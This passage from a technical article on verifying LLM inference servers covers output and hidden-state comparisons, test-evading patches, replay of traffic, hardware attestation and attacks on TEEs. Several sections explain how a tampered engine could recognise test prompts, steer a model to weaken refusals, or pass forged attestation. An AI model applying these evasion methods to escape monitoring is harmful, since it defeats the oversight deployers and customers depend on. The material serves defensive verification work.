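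Averaging the margins works well for a change that affects every reply, but it dilutes the effect of a rare one. In one experiment, a simulated fault made the sampler choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Averaging missed this on the largest model, while a score that counted only the most extreme margins detected it after 10,000 tokens.

Other methods compare hidden states instead of tokens. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server records the 128 largest values in the final hidden state every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. A trusted engine recalculates the values and counts how many differ in rough size. Up to 38 differences are attributed to rounding. Unaltered set-ups on various GPUs produced at most 28 differences, while every test with a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67.

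Karvonen and colleagues also proposed a method of this type, Activation-DiFR. It uses a random projection to reduce each hidden state to a few numbers and measures how far apart the two engines' numbers are. On the largest model, it needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999.

These records are less reliable if the server is suspect, because its own software makes them. A hostile patch could run the model twice, once normally for the record and once with steering for the customer's reply. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider using a cheaper model would gain nothing from this, since it would have to run the full model anyway. That argument does not apply to someone who wants to change the answers and accepts the extra computation.

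### Altered precision, substituted models and steering

| Method | Altered precision | Altered or substituted models | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit weights | Fine-tuned and substituted models | Watermarks |
| First-token probabilities | None | Fine-tuning, deleted weights, random noise in weights | None |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights; 8-bit storage of earlier results | None | Temperature, seed, simulated sampler fault |
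| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights; 8-bit storage of earlier results | None | None |
| TOPLOC | 16-bit against 32-bit calculation | Substituted models | Hidden system prompts |

None of these experiments steered a model's activations. The comparisons of scores and hidden states would probably detect strong steering, since it changes both directly. It is less certain that they would detect weak steering. Ong and colleagues expect minor prompt changes or slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than the changes they tested.

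The company can measure whether its tests detect steering before its own model's refusals weaken. It installs a steering plugin on an isolated test server and adds a vector known to weaken refusals, starting at a low strength. It raises the strength in steps and records the strength at which each test first detects the change and the strength at which the model first complies with more disallowed prompts. If refusals weaken before any test detects the change, the company needs more prompts or a lower threshold.

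### When only one request in 10,000 triggers the change

All the calculations so far concern changes that affect many replies. Suppose instead that a patch changes the reply to one request in 10,000, for example only when a customer mentions a particular laptop. If test prompts are random draws from the same kinds of request, the chance that at least one of n prompts triggers the change is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

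For 100 prompts, this is about 1%. To reach 95%, the company needs about 30,000 prompts, which would take 300 days at 100 a day.

The company could also trigger the change without noticing it. One extra compliant reply among 30,000 would not visibly change the count, so the company has to compare every reply with the known-good build's. If the trigger is a secret phrase that no ordinary customer would use, random prompts will almost certainly never contain it, however many the company sends.

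### How a patch could recognise a test

Even a patch that often changes the model's outputs can go undetected if it recognises tests and switches itself off. A patch inside the engine can compare each prompt with a stored list of canary prompts. It can also look for signs of a test, such as a temperature of zero, a request for probabilities, a one-token limit, or a conversation without the deployer's system prompt. Before the server opens to customers, every request is a test, so the patch does not need these signs and could behave normally for the first 1,000 requests.

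Chauvin and colleagues note in their work on first-token probabilities that a provider could identify monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those. Karvonen and colleagues similarly warn that a dishonest provider could run the proper model only at temperature zero.

The company keeps testing after customers arrive, which makes the tests harder to recognise. It sends the daily prompts through the same load balancer as the shop's traffic, with the usual system prompt and settings, and spreads them over the day. Each day it draws 100 disallowed prompts from a private pool of 2,000, so it can go 20 days without repeating one. If the company keeps adding to the pool, a patch built from last month's prompts would miss most of the new ones.

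Rotating the prompts doesn't help against a patch that recognises a type of request. A patch could leave the model unchanged whenever a prompt looked harmful and make it give false answers only about returns. The disallowed prompts would never reveal this, however often the company changed them.

### Replaying real traffic

The company can check replies that customers have already received instead of sending more tests, so that a patch has no test requests to detect. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a related arrangement in a project that trained a model partly on computers it did not control. Validators used TOPLOC to check randomly chosen batches of replies. The computers' owners did not know which batches the validators would choose, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

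On the company's system, the load balancer assigns a random seed to every request and saves the conversation, the settings and the final reply. Because this happens outside the engine, a patch can't alter the record. Each night a separate server builds the prompt from the saved conversation with its own chat template and calculates the Token-DiFR margins for the reply. It first has to convert the reply back into tokens, which occasionally splits a word differently from the original and adds some noise.

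The check needs little extra computing. At the speed Thinking Machines measured for standard vLLM, one GPU could regenerate all 10,000 of the shop's daily replies in about four and a half minutes, if each had about 100 tokens and the prompts were similarly short. Reading the finished replies should take less time than regenerating them. The company can therefore check all its traffic and reach 30,000 requests in three days.

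If the separate server runs the same approved image, the comparison can reveal tampering that happened after the review, but not a backdoor that the reviewers missed, because the backdoor will change both servers in the same way. The company therefore also replays traffic on the reference it used for the hardware fix, which is the official engine on another type of GPU. The results for other 8-billion-parameter models suggest that the different GPU will add little noise.

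Some false alarms will remain, because about one token in 100,000 for Llama 3.1 8B had a margin above 4.3 even though nothing was wrong. The shop's replies contain about a million tokens a day, so a limit of 4.3 would flag about ten a day, few enough for an engineer to read. This figure leaves out the roughly 0.04% of tokens that the trusted engine's sampling filters had excluded. The company has to score those separately, without the filters.

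A false answer such as "14 days" would stand out at this limit, but a subtle change to a single reply might not. Even 4-bit weights took about 300 tokens to detect reliably, three times the length of a typical reply from the shop. Replay also finds a problem only after a customer has seen it, and it requires the company to keep customers' messages. The company deletes them after a week and lets engineers read only the conversations that the comparison flags.

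A flagged reply may have an innocent cause. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B and replayed the replies on their own server. Two providers' results were close to what they advertised, and three differed more. Two of those three used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounted for much of the difference. So the method can detect a change in how a server assembles its prompts, but someone still has to find the cause.

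When the company's replay flags a reply, an engineer sends the same conversation to the live server and repeats the stage-by-stage comparison. If the live server now answers correctly, the engineer keeps the case open, because a patch's effect could depend on the time of day or on who sent the request.

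## Proving to others what is running

The electronics shop sees only replies, so it cannot inspect the company's workers. If the company says it runs the published weights with one small hardware fix, the shop, an auditor and a consumer regulator all have to take its word for it. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine loaded, can give them better evidence.

### From measurement to signed report

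Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. On servers this is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and protects so that the host's administrators cannot read or alter it. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. An intruder who controlled the host could falsify the results of the company's start-up checks, and either technology would address that weakness.

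Suppose the company moves its server into such a virtual machine. The shop's website then verifies the server before it sends a customer's question:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first software it loads, such as the firmware and the kernel. The result, M, is called the measurement.
2. The shop's program sends a challenge n, a random number it has never used before.
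3. The virtual machine asks the processor for a report that contains M and a hash of n and the virtual machine's public key pk. The processor signs it with a key that should never leave the chip:

   report = Sign(M, H(n, pk))

4. The shop's program checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks that the report includes n, which rules out an old report, and that M equals the value the company published.
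5. If everything matches, the program sends the question, encrypted so that only the holder of the private key for pk can read it.

Attested TLS combines these steps with an encrypted connection. The attestation report shows that some genuine machine is running the expected software, but not where that machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client could verify a legitimate server but still encrypt its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

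A report can also identify the individual chip, so the company gives the shop a list of the company's chips, and the shop's program rejects reports from any others. This makes a compromised machine elsewhere less useful to an attacker, but it doesn't help if the attacker has compromised one of the listed machines.

### Adding the GPUs

The processor's report does not by itself cover the GPUs, which run the forward pass. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each Blackwell GPU has its own signing key, fused into the chip during manufacturing. A verification service compares the GPU's signed report and the processor's measurements with known-good values, normally once, at start-up.

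The data also has to stay protected as it moves between chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the link between the CPU and the GPU, and the links between GPUs in a multi-GPU machine. The company needs both because its two workers exchange partial results in every layer.

An outsider can verify the GPU's report directly or leave this to software inside the virtual machine. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that takes the second approach and serves Qwen3-32B on one Nvidia H100. vLLM starts only if a program successfully checks the GPU's report and confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode. That program is part of the configuration that the processor's report covers, so users don't have to check the GPU's report themselves.

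The GPU's report describes its firmware and settings, not the kernels that vLLM sends to it. A steering patch would not change that report, so evidence about patches has to come from the CPU.

### A patch the measurement misses

Suppose the company's first design measures only a base image, which contains the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel and a small program that starts containers. The host then specifies which container this program runs and how.

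An employee edits the launch command so that it mounts an altered Python file over the vLLM file that prepares the output. The server now tells customers that they have 14 days to return a laptop instead of 30. The base image has not changed, so neither has M. The shop's program accepts the server because the signature is genuine, the challenge is fresh, and M matches the published value.

To prevent this, the company has to connect M to everything that loads later. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes one way. Tinfoil runs open-weight models in confidential virtual machines and lists each deployment's container images and model in a configuration file. It puts the file's hash in the kernel's command line, which M covers. During boot, a program checks the file against that hash.

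The company does the same with its signed manifest. If the employee adds the mount without editing the manifest, the server won't start. If they also edit the manifest, its hash and M both change, so the shop's program rejects the server.

| What could carry a patch | How the shop would see a change |
|---|---|
| Entrypoint, arguments and environment variables | The manifest lists their exact values |
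| Mounted files | The manifest lists each mount and the hash of its contents |
| Plugins and Python start-up files | The manifest contains the digest of the image that holds them |
| Weights, chat template and model code | The manifest contains a hash that covers all of them |
| Compiled kernels from an earlier container | The company keeps none, and the engine compiles them again in protected memory |
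| Code that arrives after start-up | The report would not show it, so the approved software has to refuse it |

Shiina and colleagues' prototype covers much of this list. Its attestation includes image digests, start-up commands and mounts, and a measured loader checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration before vLLM can load them. The prototype runs vLLM 0.31.0 with a patch for confidential computing. If the image includes such a patch, anyone who compares digests can tell that the engine is not the official one. A deployer who copies the design should also make sure it fixes the values of the environment variables.

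Weights need special treatment because they are large and load late. Tinfoil stores them on a read-only disk and calculates a tree of hashes over the disk's blocks, with one root hash at the top. Linux checks each block against the root hash as vLLM reads it. With 4 KB blocks, the company's 16 GB of weights would fill about 3.9 million blocks, but the manifest would need only one 32-byte hash. Checking blocks as they are read also catches changes made between hashing and loading, which the company's checker would miss.

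Tinfoil also offers encrypted storage that survives a restart. It describes the contents as data rather than code, leaves them out of the measurement, and does not prevent someone from restoring an older copy. Storing vLLM's cache of compiled kernels there would put code outside what attestation covers, so Tinfoil recompiles its kernels at every start.

### Code that loads later

Another approach is to record code as it loads. *Attestable Audit* (2026) combines the launch measurement with a log from IMA, a part of the Linux kernel that hashes files as programs use them. The measured server then calculates the hash of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the signed evidence. To prevent anyone from removing an entry afterwards, a system can fold each new item c into a running value r:

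r' = H(r, H(c))

Changing, removing or reordering an item gives a different final value.

A log made by Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can miss a Python patch. A common IMA policy records the programs that the kernel starts, the libraries it maps as code, and the files that the root user reads. Python reads a plugin's source file as ordinary data, so if vLLM runs as user 2000 rather than root, this policy would not record the plugin. The company running the server would have to extend the policy to cover every file in the Python package directories.

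Neither the measurement nor the log detects a function that a program creates in memory. A downloader like the one in the October LiteLLM malware could change the engine after the processor signs its report. The company therefore blocks outgoing connections from the virtual machine and configures it to refuse requests to open a shell.

Attestation also can't show that the hardware fix took effect. When worker 1 failed to import the plugin, every file on the server was correct, so M would have been correct too. The shop relies on the launcher to catch such a failure, and it knows the launcher's check ran because the launcher is in the measured image.

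### Two services with public logs

A matching measurement is useful only if the shop knows which software it corresponds to. The company could also publish one value for most customers and a different one for the shop. A public log makes this harder to hide if operators can add entries but not remove them.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a user's iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the public log. Apple's own staff have no privileged access to a running server, even during an outage, and the system provides no way to gain it by loading more software. Those rules would exclude most of the runtime patches that vLLM's operators use.

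Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says that outsiders can check that the log is consistent, download the binaries for each release, and boot, modify and debug a release in a virtual environment on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. However, Apple adapts the boot process and kernel for this environment, and researchers use demonstration models in it, so they are not examining a live server.

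Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) criticises the design because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what it can guarantee to users. Apple makes the hardware, writes the software and runs the service, so a user who distrusts Apple has no independent party to rely on for the signature. Settings may also change without a new release, because a contents list of Apple's security guide captured by ConductAtlas includes an appendix on services whose configuration can be updated at runtime.

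Tinfoil relies on AMD, Intel and Nvidia for hardware. It publishes the source code of its security-critical components. An outsider can rebuild its virtual machine image and should get the same bytes. For each release, an automated workflow calculates the expected measurements and records them in Sigstore's public log.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|
| What the log lists | Production software images | Expected measurements for each release |
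| What outsiders can study | Released binaries | Source code, configuration files and release records |
| What outsiders can run | A release in a virtual environment | Their own build of the virtual machine image |
| What remains out of reach | Live servers | Billing software; some model servers, which restrict incoming connections |

Tinfoil's customers normally verify a router, which then verifies the model servers. The router contains a fixed list of the repositories it accepts for each model, but takes the latest release from each. If an intruder took over the release workflow, as happened at LiteLLM, and published an altered chat template, the router would probably accept the new release. The log would contain evidence of the change, but someone would have to look for it. The shop avoids this risk by connecting directly to the company's server and accepting only measurements that its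 own auditor has approved.

Shiina and colleagues warn that a log's operator could show different people different histories, each of which looks complete. Readers can detect this by comparing the histories they see or by relying on independent witnesses.

Most large providers do not yet offer customers this kind of evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer attested inference through their model services, although suitable infrastructure already exists. It estimates that providers could comply if a regulator required attested inference within two to three years. Shiina and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic are both working on it.

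### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the processor signing only true reports. Since September 2025, several research groups have shown how to break that assumption.

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker needs | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical access to an Intel server with older DDR4 memory | Stolen key signs false reports |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access to a server with DDR5 memory | Stolen keys, in some cases including those that sign reports |
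| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of an AMD server's firmware and host software | A malicious image passes as a trusted one |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the host software and a brief visit to the server | A backdoored virtual machine passes as a trusted one on Intel TDX |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of an AMD server's firmware and host software, and a device such as a graphics card | A malicious virtual machine's reports describe a harmless image |

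TEE.fail records encrypted memory traffic using a device placed between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device can be built for under $1,000. Intel and AMD encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys. Someone with a stolen signing key can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also showed that stolen keys can defeat Nvidia's GPU protection. If the virtual machine is responsible for checking the GPU, a false processor report would hide the fact that nobody had checked the GPU.

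According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Both responded similarly to the DDRop attack, which they consider outside their threat models because it requires physical access. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians have that access. Their device costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. It drops selected memory writes, so the processor continues with old data. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to replace a malicious virtual machine's measurement with that of a legitimate one.

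If the company keeps the server in its own building, the shop is relying on hardware that the company could tamper with. The shop gets better evidence if the server is in a data centre run by someone else, since tampering would then require the operator's help or a breach of its security.

Fabricked and Mior need no physical access to the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how Mior interferes with the table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers then used AMD's debugging commands to read and write a protected virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. A host with that access could wait until the shop had verified the server, then change the engine's code in memory. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) covers StackWarp,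 a flaw that also lets a malicious host run code inside a protected virtual machine.

AMD treats these software attacks as flaws to fix. It released updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025 and has published firmware updates for Fabricked, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports. AMD lists firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026, but did not plan to give server makers the platform update until December. The shop's program should therefore check the firmware version in each report and reject the report if that version lacks the fixes. Nobody is known to have used any of these attacks to disguise an altered inference engine.

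### Attestation or recomputation

The shop can also check the replies by running them through a trusted engine, as the company does each night. Because the weights are public, the shop can do this without the company's permission or special hardware in the company's server, but it needs the settings, the chat template and the random seed for each request.

| Method | Extra computing | What the shop has to trust |
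|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Nvidia's results suggest as little as 2%; Tinfoil estimates 5–7% | The hardware makers, whoever has physical access, and the people who reviewed the approved software |
| Recomputing every reply | About 20–33% of the original computing | Its own engine and copy of the weights |
| Recomputing one reply in ten | About 2–3% | The same, and a sample that the server cannot predict |

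The figures for recomputing assume, as before, that a model reads three to five times as fast as it generates. For a business the size of the shop, the difference is negligible. A day's replies take four and a half minutes of GPU time. Attestation at Tinfoil's higher figure would add about 19 seconds, and recomputing every reply would add up to a minute and a half.

Attestation has more overhead if an auditor wants to examine the model's internal values. Tinfoil (2026) describes a test in which the think tank Pour Demain ran vLLM-lens with the model GLM-5.1 on eight protected GPUs. The overhead was 33–38%, mostly from the analysis software.

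A third option is to trust the processor but not the GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) presents Veriattn, which runs inside a processor's TEE and verifies attention results computed by an ordinary GPU. An attacker who altered the GPU's software would have to get false results past that check. The method still depends on the processor, so an attack such as TEE.fail would threaten it too.

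The shop uses both attestation and recomputation because they fail in different ways. Attestation covers code that acts only on a rare request, even if that request never arrives, but a backdoor that the reviewers missed will still pass. Recomputation can reveal such a backdoor when it changes a reply, and a forged hardware report doesn't affect the result. But recomputation suits a regulator poorly, because the regulator may have no right to read customers' conversations and would have to rely on test requests, which a patch might recognise as tests.

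If a reply fails the shop's recomputation even though the server's report was valid, the shop first rules out a different template or seed as the cause. It then asks its auditor to rebuild the approved image and run the same request on another machine. If the rebuilt image produces the same wrong reply, the fault is in software that the auditor approved. If the reply is correct, the auditor examines the original server's firmware, memory modules and access records.
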